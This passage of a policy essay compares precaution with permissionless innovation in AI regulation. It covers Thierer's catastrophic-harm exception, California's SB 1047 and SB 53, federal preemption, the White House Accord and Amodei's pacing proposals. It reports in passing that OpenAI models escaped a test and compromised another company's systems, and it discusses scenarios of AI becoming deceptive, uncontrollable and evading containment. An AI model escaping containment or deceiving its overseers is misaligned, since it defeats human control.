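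More and Wood disagreed partly about how to combine probabilities. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, such as the AI being deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If all eight are necessary, the probability that they all hold is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones holding. At 50 per cent each, the product is about 0.4 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 43 per cent, so the method does not guarantee a small number. Wood objected that AI could cause catastrophe in many ways, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between systems, and that these probabilities add up. Ten independent routes at 1 per cent each give a total of nearly 10 per cent.

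More had been uneasy about multiplying, and he conceded that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. But he still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to assess the scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone.

Wood also wanted regulation to distinguish harm from ruin. He argued that people can learn from local failures, but that a possible global failure calls for a different approach. More answered that his proposals, which included liability, product recalls and insurance, would slow AI compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central department of AI because he expected it to behave like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and to fall under the influence of the companies it regulated. He confirmed that the principle starts from a presumption in favour of freedom to innovate, but did not say whether the presumption should weaken when a failure could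 be global.

In January 2026, More debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that building superintelligence would kill everyone. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, arguing that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help to prevent it. Yet in *A conversation with Max More*, a podcast by Giulio Prisco, he doubted that current kinds of language model would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, the danger from superintelligence is less urgent, but a delay would also lead to fewer deaths than his argument about ageing suggests.

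## Permissionless innovation as a rule for public policy

Most readers of More's principle were transhumanists, but a very similar idea entered ordinary American politics as "permissionless innovation." *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) treated "the proactionary principle" and "permissionless innovation" as two labels for one belief, that governments should let people try new technologies unless there is a strong reason to stop them. "Permissionless innovation" originally described how engineers had built the internet. Thierer made it a rule for lawmakers and applied it to every technology, including AI.

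### From network design to law

The internet carries packets of data without regard to what is in them. The programs that turn the packets into a web page or a phone call run on the computers at either end. Anyone who writes such a program can therefore offer it to every connected user, and the companies that own the cables don't have to change anything or agree to it. Tim Berners-Lee released the World Wide Web this way in 1991. In this first meaning, "permissionless" describes a network engineered so that people can release new programs without its owner's permission.

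In its second meaning, permissionless innovation is innovation that doesn't need the government's permission. A country can have one kind without the other. China licenses commercial websites, although they run on the same open protocols as websites elsewhere. A network owner can also shut out rivals without the state's help, and sometimes only a regulator can stop it. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made AT&T let customers connect other companies' equipment to its telephone network, which later helped people go online with modems. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, asked Congress in 2006 for rules to stop broadband companies favouring some online services over others. Thierer opposed such rules.

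Cerf used the phrase "permissionless innovation" in a 2012 newspaper article against giving a United Nations agency more control over the internet. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) cited the article for the claim that permissionless innovation produced the internet's economic benefits, and explained the term as the freedom to offer new services without asking regulators first. Cerf was also worried about governments, so this is a fair use of his article. But Thierer extended the argument from the internet to taxis, drones, home rentals and genetic tests, which have no protocol that lets strangers connect safely.

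He connects the two meanings through American policy in the 1990s. In the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) gives most of the credit to a few decisions that both parties supported. One was Section 230, a short provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be sued as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. Under Section 230, online services are not treated as the publishers of what other people post, and they can remove offensive material without losing that protection. Thierer doubts that today's internet would exist without it.

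The next year the Clinton administration issued its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which called for the private sector to lead and for industry to regulate itself where possible. It said any necessary laws should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". In 1998 Congress barred discriminatory taxes on the internet.

Congress was less restrained than this history suggests. The same 1996 Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck down that provision in 1997 for violating freedom of speech. Some of the internet's early freedom therefore came from the Constitution rather than from politicians deciding to wait and see.

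Thierer also emphasizes an older ban on using the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, for commercial profit. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that such use was illegal. He presents the ban as a clear case of opportunity cost, because nobody could see what it had prevented until the government lifted it in the early 1990s and online business grew rapidly. He is right that a restriction can prevent benefits that nobody sees. But the government was setting terms for a network it had paid for, and private companies such as CompuServe were already selling their own online services. Lifting the ban opened a public asset to commercial use, which is different from removing a safety rule.

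### The rule and what it leaves in place

Under Thierer's rule, people may try new technologies and business models without prior approval. Anyone who wants to restrict them in advance has to make "a compelling case" that they will bring serious harm. Society deals with other problems later, if they appear. By 2016 he had added that the case for a restriction must rigorously compare benefits and costs, and that permissionless innovation is an aspiration and "not an absolutist position".

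He never says how compelling the case has to be, and his wording varies. At one point in the book he rejects preventive restrictions unless there is clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". Nobody can have such evidence about a technology that nobody has used yet, so this wording would rule out preventive restrictions on anything truly new. A cost-benefit test is easier to meet because it can include harms that are only likely.

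Thierer describes the precautionary principle in its most extreme form, as a rule that holds back inventions until their developers prove that they will not harm anyone, or even any cultural norm or tradition. This version is stricter than the Wingspread Statement and very different from the Rio Declaration. He partly corrected it in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), where he conceded that precaution is not always as rigid as its critics suggest and that both precaution and permissionless innovation are hard to define.

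The rule leaves a good deal of law in force. In the first edition, Thierer lists the remedies he prefers:

- Injury law makes a company pay for damage its product causes.
- Property, trespass and "peeping Tom" laws cover many invasions of privacy.
- Contract law holds companies to their promises.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. To be unfair, a practice must do substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh.
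- Disclosure rules, where regulation is still needed, are better than restrictions.

The 2022 essay adds product recalls and "soft law" to these, meaning standards, codes of conduct and other norms that courts don't enforce directly. Thierer also ranks responses to risk in the order prohibition, advance regulation, resilience and adaptation, and he prefers the last two. He took the idea of resilience from Wildavsky but narrowed it, since his examples are mostly education, labelling and self-regulation rather than wealth and spare capacity.

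This list of remedies fits awkwardly with his favourite precedent, the early internet. He says that lawsuits after harm should do much of what licences would otherwise do, but Section 230 protects online services from many such lawsuits, and his 2016 book recommends keeping that protection. Because the early internet had no licences and not much liability for what users posted, its success is weak evidence about a system in which companies launch freely and pay for the damage.

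Thierer's best example of how asking permission can hurt a company is Free World Dialup, an American start-up that offered free voice calls over the internet. According to its former lawyer Jonathan Askin, whom Thierer quotes, the company asked the FCC to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it. The FCC agreed, but took 18 months. Meanwhile Skype launched without asking, gained a two-year head start and won the market. Even a favourable answer can come too late for a small company. But Skype was European, so the example does not support the common claim that Europe stifles innovation.

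Thierer also proposes that every new technology law expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renew it. This makes sense for rules about a fast-changing product, because the rules' effects are soon visible. It would work badly for a rule against a rare disaster. If no disaster had occurred by the renewal date, lawmakers couldn't tell whether the rule had prevented one or the danger had always been small.

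### The exception for catastrophic harm

After the first edition came out, readers kept asking Thierer when precaution does make sense. In a new section of the 2016 book, he answers that it may be justified for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not for harms that are improbable, intangible, distant, reversible and trivial. He leaves out mixed cases, such as a harm that is improbable but catastrophic.

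He has restated the exception several times since, including in the 2022 essay and in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where he now works. The latest version is in the institute's *Weekend Interview*, from about 2025. The wording matters a great deal for AI, so the last column of the table applies each version to an invented claim that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone within 20 years.

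| Where | Conditions | Joined by | Does the claim qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, 2014 | Extreme in character; a direct threat to physical well-being | "and" | Yes |
| Thierer, 2016, main statement | Tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | Commas only | Not if all four are needed, because 20 years is not immediate |
| Thierer, 2016, three pages later | Immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | "or" | Yes |
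| Thierer, 2022 | Highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, directly threatening to life and limb | "or" | Yes |
| Thierer, 2023, on killer robots | Tangible, irreversible, catastrophic | "and" | Yes, if extinction by AI counts as tangible |
| R Street Institute, interview | Highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | "and" | No |

If "and" joins the conditions, the exception excludes nearly every argument about extinction, because few people who worry about extinction think it is both highly probable and immediate. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, but it would fail the probability test, so the exception would not apply however many deaths were expected. The 1974 warning about chlorofluorocarbons would also have failed the probability test.

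If the conditions for the exception are joined by "or", a technology has to meet only one of them. Death is irreversible, so any new car or medicine that will kill somebody would qualify. Thierer's default of permissionless innovation would then not apply to most of the technologies he wants to protect.

He probably means neither that all five conditions must hold nor that any one is enough. He cites the restrictions on uranium and bazookas as justified, but most people who wanted a bazooka would never fire it at anyone, and the damage from one would fall well short of catastrophe, so the bazooka ban fails a test that requires all five conditions. In the 2022 essay he wrote that some police profiling software may already meet the test. Its harm is serious but hardly catastrophic, so this example works only if the conditions are joined by "or". He also treats human cloning and genetic modification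 as special cases because they affect "what it means to be human", which is not one of the five conditions.

The conditions are most sensibly read as factors to weigh together, so that enough of one makes up for a shortage of another. In 2016 he asked whether the downsides of a technology are "so potentially catastrophic" that trial and error cannot continue, which suggests that severity can outweigh doubt. On this reading, the 5 per cent claim has to be considered, and the debate becomes one about the evidence for that figure. An opponent of AI regulation who quotes only the interview version can avoid that debate.

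Harms that meet the exception do not justify a ban, either. In 2016 Thierer wrote that they could require "at least a light version" of precaution, and in the interview he said only that there were "higher grounds" for some variant of it.

### What Thierer says about AI

Thierer has applied the rule to AI since at least 2016, when he and Castillo recommended it to the White House. Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) stated it more fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. They noted fears about jobs, inequality and physical harm, and advised "prudence, patience" because AI was at a "nascent stage". An early stage is a reason to wait only if waiting brings knowledge before the technology becomes hard to change. They did not say what would mark the end of this stage. AI had changed by 2025, but Thierer's advice was nearly the same.

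In the 2022 essay, Thierer applied Wildavsky's case for trial and error to AI, arguing that most of its failures will be mundane and hard to foresee. The argument is persuasive for a chatbot that gives bad advice or software that rejects good job applicants. Thierer treated autonomous weapons differently. He thought "killer robots" already met the test for precaution and that it was "abundantly clear" that their unrestricted use would be catastrophic.

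The 2023 study is Thierer's main discussion of extinction. It appeared three months after the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Thierer argues mostly that the proposed remedies would fail or do harm, and he makes little effort to show that superintelligent AI would be safe.

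Thierer first argues that a pause would be futile. Governments will not agree to hold back while their rivals advance, and those that sign a treaty may break it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme. Around the time of the open letter, the British government announced £900 million for computing, including a machine to run large AI models. American agencies had allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in 2022. Enforcing a pause would also require controlling computing power, which Thierer considers much harder than controlling uranium, since code is intangible and researchers can work on ordinary consumer hardware.

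The biological weapons case is strong, but his point about hardware, which relies on a source from 2016, applies mainly to small models. Companies now train the most powerful systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find these data centres more easily than a laboratory growing anthrax, at least until better methods make such training cheap. He also acknowledges that the world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, though he says nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to treaties and how much to the expense of the weapons. The argument that control is futile is an objection to a worldwide ban, and does not show that a national safety rule for a country's own developers would achieve nothing.

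Thierer's second argument is that global control would be dangerous. He is responding to Nick Bostrom, who has discussed worldwide surveillance as a possible defence against technologies that would let a few people destroy civilisation. Thierer replies that a body able to watch every laboratory in real time could become a tyranny, and he quotes another writer, who says global totalitarianism "is its own existential risk". He adds that such surveillance would frighten scientists away from useful research. I don't think many advocates of AI safety laws would disagree with him about real-time surveillance of all research, and most ask for much less. Thierer sees more merit in some of Bostrom's other suggestions, such as restricting key materials and doing more risk assessment, at least for killer robots.

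Thierer's third argument is that restricting AI carries its own risks. Slower AI could leave people without technologies that reduce other dangers, and a country that tried to enforce a ban abroad could start a war. Even robot weapons might spare civilians by striking more precisely, though Thierer adds that they might also make wars easier to begin. As with Sunstein's arsenic case, these are good reasons to count the risks on both sides. But Thierer doesn't estimate any of the risks, so the reader cannot tell which side's are larger.

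In the interview he called attempts to limit computing power a "war on computation" and counted 820 AI bills pending in the United States. He warned that American regulators had used precaution to drive nuclear power practically out of existence. That is an exaggeration, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, but few new ones have opened in the past thirty years. He also complained that AI companies were trying to use regulation as a "moat" against competitors. Licences do carry this danger, because a large company can afford lawyers and testing staff that a small one cannot.

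### How the idea spread

The language of the debate has helped Thierer's side. The R Street Institute, summarizing another of his 2023 papers, describes AI under permissionless innovation as "innocent until proven guilty". The comparison is catchy but poor. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, but a company that has to test a product before selling it is not being punished, and nobody presumes that a new aircraft is safe until it crashes. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir (2021) complained that some policymakers in the United States and Britain had come to present precaution in technology as little better than smashing machines.

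Marc Andreessen took the idea to a much larger audience. He co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. His "patron saints" include Kevin Kelly, the essayist Virginia Postrel and the economist Frédéric Bastiat, all of whom Thierer also quotes. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws.

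Unlike Thierer, Andreessen makes no exception for catastrophic harm. He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". By the same reasoning, people who rush a dangerous technology are equally responsible for the deaths it causes. Calling delay murder does not show whether AI is a useful technology being delayed or a dangerous one being rushed.

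### Did light rules make the internet?

Both men rely on history. The United States left the internet alone and produced Google, Amazon and Facebook, while Europe regulated it and produced few companies of that size. Thierer called the American record "proof positive" that policy attitudes matter.

The different results in the United States and Europe are weak evidence for the effect of policy, because much else differed. The American government, for example, paid for the early networks. Europe's rules were also less restrictive than the argument implies. The European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 wrote permissionless innovation into law by forbidding member states to require prior authorisation for online services. It also protected companies that hosted other people's material, though more narrowly than Section 230. Europe's general data protection law, the GDPR, took effect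 only in 2018, when large American companies already dominated. The early rules did differ, however, because a 1995 European directive restricted the use of personal data.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made the fullest case against the popular version in "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024). She attributes Europe's lag mainly to other causes. European start-ups face many languages and national legal systems, while American ones have a single large market. European companies also find it harder to raise money for risky ventures, bankruptcy law there treats failed founders more harshly, and the United States has been better at attracting talented immigrants. On her account, Europe might still not produce a company like Google if it dropped its digital rules.

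Her argument means that we can't infer from American success that light regulation caused it. Regulation still has drawbacks, and she accepts that badly timed rules can lock in early designs. Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have been worthless or invasive, but probably not all. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives a more recent American example. Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, and the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state because compliance was too costly. Thierer is probably right that heavy rules suppress some innovation, but wrong to use the internet boom to measure how much.

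### Were the harms corrected later?

The rule also assumes that society can deal with problems as they appear. As evidence, Thierer cites privacy scares that faded, such as those over cameras, caller ID and Gmail. People got used to the technology, developed etiquette for it and decided its benefits were worth having. Critics objected in 2004 to Gmail scanning messages to choose advertisements, but it had 425 million users by 2012.

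People did adapt, but in some of these cases the law also changed. The FCC required telephone companies to let callers hide their numbers from caller identification free of charge. Google stopped scanning Gmail messages for advertising only in 2017, after years of complaints and lawsuits. Thierer chose examples in which the fears now look excessive, so his examples cannot show how often fears turn out to be right. In 2016 he wrote that the alleged harms of commercial data collection were "almost never substantiated" and that the collection was not excluding anyone. Three years later the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with letting advertisers hide housing advertisements from people because of their race, religion or sex.

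The same year, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking privacy promises it had made in an earlier settlement. This is the kind of remedy Thierer recommends, and it worked, but a political consultancy had already obtained data on as many as 87 million users. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 and did not substantially reduce its protection until 2018, when it did so for services that help sex traffickers. By that time, billions of people and thousands of businesses depended on the companies Section 230 protected, which made any larger change harder.

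Gregory Dickinson, a legal scholar, defends this kind of slowness. He argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws they don't need. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and publishers censored themselves for decades to avoid regulation. Dickinson thinks lawmakers know too little to regulate a changing technology well, that large companies will shape the rules, and that agencies find it hard to update old ones. He would rely mostly on general laws on injury, contract, property and crime, which judges can adapt case by case. He thinks new legislation should be "rare, modest, and general".

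His examples are mainly fears about morals, which have generally proved unfounded, whereas fears of machines that can kill people have more often been justified. Dickinson includes elevators among his scares, but he also says that early goods lifts were unreliable, often with catastrophic results. Elevators later became safer partly because of better brakes and partly because of building codes and inspections.

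General law does not always adapt, either. After small cameras spread in the 1880s, two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, proposed a legal right to privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to recognise one when a young woman sued over a flour company's use of her portrait on its posters without her permission. The state legislature created the right the next year, and Georgia's courts recognised a similar one in 1905 without legislation. Waiting worked in both states, but the right came about fifteen years after the problem appeared.

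Dickinson's longest example is the printing press. The English Crown at first punished authors and printers after publication. This failed because by the time officials found a seditious pamphlet, there were too many copies to collect, so the Crown began to license printers and approve books in advance. The censors were right that punishment could not undo a publication that anyone could copy, though few readers today would take their side, and Dickinson tells this as a story of fear and power. Punishment cannot undo the publication of an AI model either, and a dangerous model could do far more harm than a pamphlet.

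## Liability after harm or approval before release: the dispute over AI safety laws

Thierer's rule of permissionless innovation leaves most harms to the courts, which act after the damage is done. Since 2024, American lawmakers have argued about whether that is enough for the most powerful AI models. At one extreme, a developer can release a model whenever it likes and pays for any damage. At the other, it must satisfy a regulator first, as the maker of a new airliner does. Most bills fall between these extremes, and the arguments against precaution apply to some much better than to others.

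### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from something like a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from something like a cyberattack on the power grid.

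The bill let developers judge the risk themselves, without requiring a licence. Late amendments allowed the state's attorney general to seek most penalties only if a model had done harm or posed an imminent threat. This made the bill closer to a liability law than to the approval process for drugs.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the bill's sponsor that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the shutdown rule would cripple open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. In the final text, the rule covered only copies under the developer's control. The other alleged harms were predictions that nobody could have measured, since no state had tried such a law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought the amended bill's benefits probably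 outweighed its drawbacks but said it was not certain.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A rule that better selected which models to cover would have answered these objections.

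### The moratorium and the transparency laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. The ban was meant to avoid a patchwork of local rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that AI would change much faster than a ten-year ban allowed for and that regulators might be left with no oversight. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

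The main evidence for the patchwork was the number of bills, such as the 820 that Thierer counted. That number is a poor measure of cost because most bills never pass, and many concern fake images or hiring software rather than the safety of advanced models. A second state law also adds little cost if its requirements are the same as the first's.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the disclosure requirements of SB 1047 but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts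 as large. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, although it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

The main duties in both laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026), a law scholar at the University of Texas, reports that startups dispute whether this threshold spares them, but he gives no figure for what they pay. Compliance probably costs little because the laws require little. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's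 models escaped a test and compromised part of another company's systems.

### Preemption and the White House Accord

The push for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

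In July the California Republican Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Its sponsors again cite the patchwork of state laws as the reason for uniform national standards, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). A single standard does save companies money, but that doesn't justify making the standard weak.

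The administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Accord itself had no dates, but in December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

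| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The usual complaints about cost hardly apply to the Accord, because a company can drop any commitment it finds too expensive. That is also the Accord's weakness, since a company is most likely to drop a commitment when keeping it would mean holding back a valuable model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework legally binding.

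Some experts expected voluntary measures to work better than compulsory ones. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round survey by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, of 24 American specialists on 11 kinds of legal measure. The panel was not very hopeful about any of them. It rated incentives for finding and disclosing risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what lowest.

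Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this result, but it measures expert opinion, not what the rules achieved. The panel rated feasibility as well as desirability, so a rule could score badly because Congress seemed unlikely to pass it. The experts answered in January and February 2025, before California's transparency law and long before the leading developers began asking for mandatory audits.

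### What the objectors say

Opponents of these laws use most of the arguments that critics of precaution made about drugs and reactors. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, Chisholm repeats the drug-lag argument. He expects AI to bring earlier diagnosis and faster drug discovery, and thinks people notice its dangers more readily than these benefits. This argument is stronger the longer a rule makes people wait, so it applies more to a year-long approval process than to a duty to publish a safety plan, which delays almost nothing.

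Chisholm also argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs that put startups out of business or deter them from entering the market. His example is drones, which American rules generally require operators to keep within sight. Amazon can afford to seek a waiver more easily than a new company can. The government proposed easing the limit in 2025 but had not done so by October 2026. The drone comparison is weaker for AI laws that exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger if the threshold were lowered, or if large developers passed their obligations on to the small companies that build on their models.

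Critics who allege regulatory capture go further, arguing that the large companies want the rules because the rules keep rivals out. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), the engineer who blogs as prof serious asks whether amplified fears about AI might favour the companies already on top. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science and technology council, was more direct. When Anthropic and OpenAI talked of slowing down together, he told them to go ahead but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

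Companies do sometimes use regulation this way, but SB 1047 does not fit the theory well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which would be strange if it had protected them. Sacks also overlooks the reason the companies gave for acting together. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, so each may want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first.

Opponents of any slowdown usually cite competition with China. They argue that if American developers have to wait for approval and Chinese developers don't, the danger will move abroad and the United States will lose its lead. Some supporters of regulation accept part of this argument. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he also wants tight controls on chip exports, which would slow China down. The objection is stronger the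 longer a rule's delay is relative to the American lead, so it has little force against incident reporting and a lot against a moratorium of several years.

The last objection is that the harm is speculative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Daniel Castro replies in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in September 2026, that this number has no empirical basis. An AI would have to become far more capable, acquire aims that conflict with ours and gain access to resources, while people failed to notice or contain it. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps in controlled settings, but never the full sequence. "A frightening scenario is not evidence that the scenario is likely," Castro writes, and he recalls the fear that the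 Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

Castro is right that 10 per cent is a personal judgment, but there is no data for a very low number either. The collider comparison does not help him much, because physicists could answer that fear with a kind of evidence nobody has for machines more capable than people. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider could produce, and they had not destroyed it.

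He also argues that better AI would give researchers better tools for finding security flaws and testing safeguards, so holding it back could make people less safe. This is Sunstein's point about risks on both sides. It is true, but it favours speed only if safety tools improve faster than the dangers grow, and Castro says only that nobody has shown the opposite. He wants governments and companies to test models for dangerous abilities and improve containment, so he differs from the more moderate supporters of regulation mainly over who can compel the tests and what happens to a model that fails.

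The blogger prof serious shares Wildavsky's worry that restrictions stop people from learning what is dangerous. He proposes instead an observatory that would collect data, incident reports and near misses, and report directly to bodies that can quickly restrict a use of AI. The proposal is sensible, but companies may not report embarrassing near misses unless a law makes them, so the observatory would need something like SB 53 to work.

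### Developers who ask for rules

Amodei had accepted much of this case for several years. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that regulators often lack the information to make good trade-offs, and he cited the Collingridge dilemma, that people cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he expected early safety laws to impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, so that lawmakers would have evidence when they needed it.

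By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence to justify stricter rules. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a risk advanced AI poses to computer security. He now wanted AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The framework addressed only four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. Amodei named the evidence that changed his mind, whereas Thierer has advised patience since 2017 without saying what would change his advice.

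In September he went further in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the idea. Then in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
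- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A much stronger model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure.

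Amodei's proposals would clearly regulate AI companies before harm occurs, but he does not want them to replace liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". Companies that obeyed the new law could still be sued, and states could set stricter rules in most areas. Sacks had complained of an approval process that would supersede product liability, but Amodei's would leave it in place.

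In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain model. Critics of precaution can cite these delays as a drawback, though Lifland thinks the wait is too short. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

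Others doubt Amodei's motives or his consistency. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by Karpf (2026), notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws. The word "imminent" would cause the same problem as "immediate" in Thierer's exception for catastrophes, because it would exclude a disaster that may come in five years.

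Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The episode somewhat supports the suspicion of regulatory capture, though here the company's interest seems to have led to a weaker rule rather than a heavier one that would burden its rivals.

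The November outline met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Its prospects may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI*.

### When liability works better than regulation

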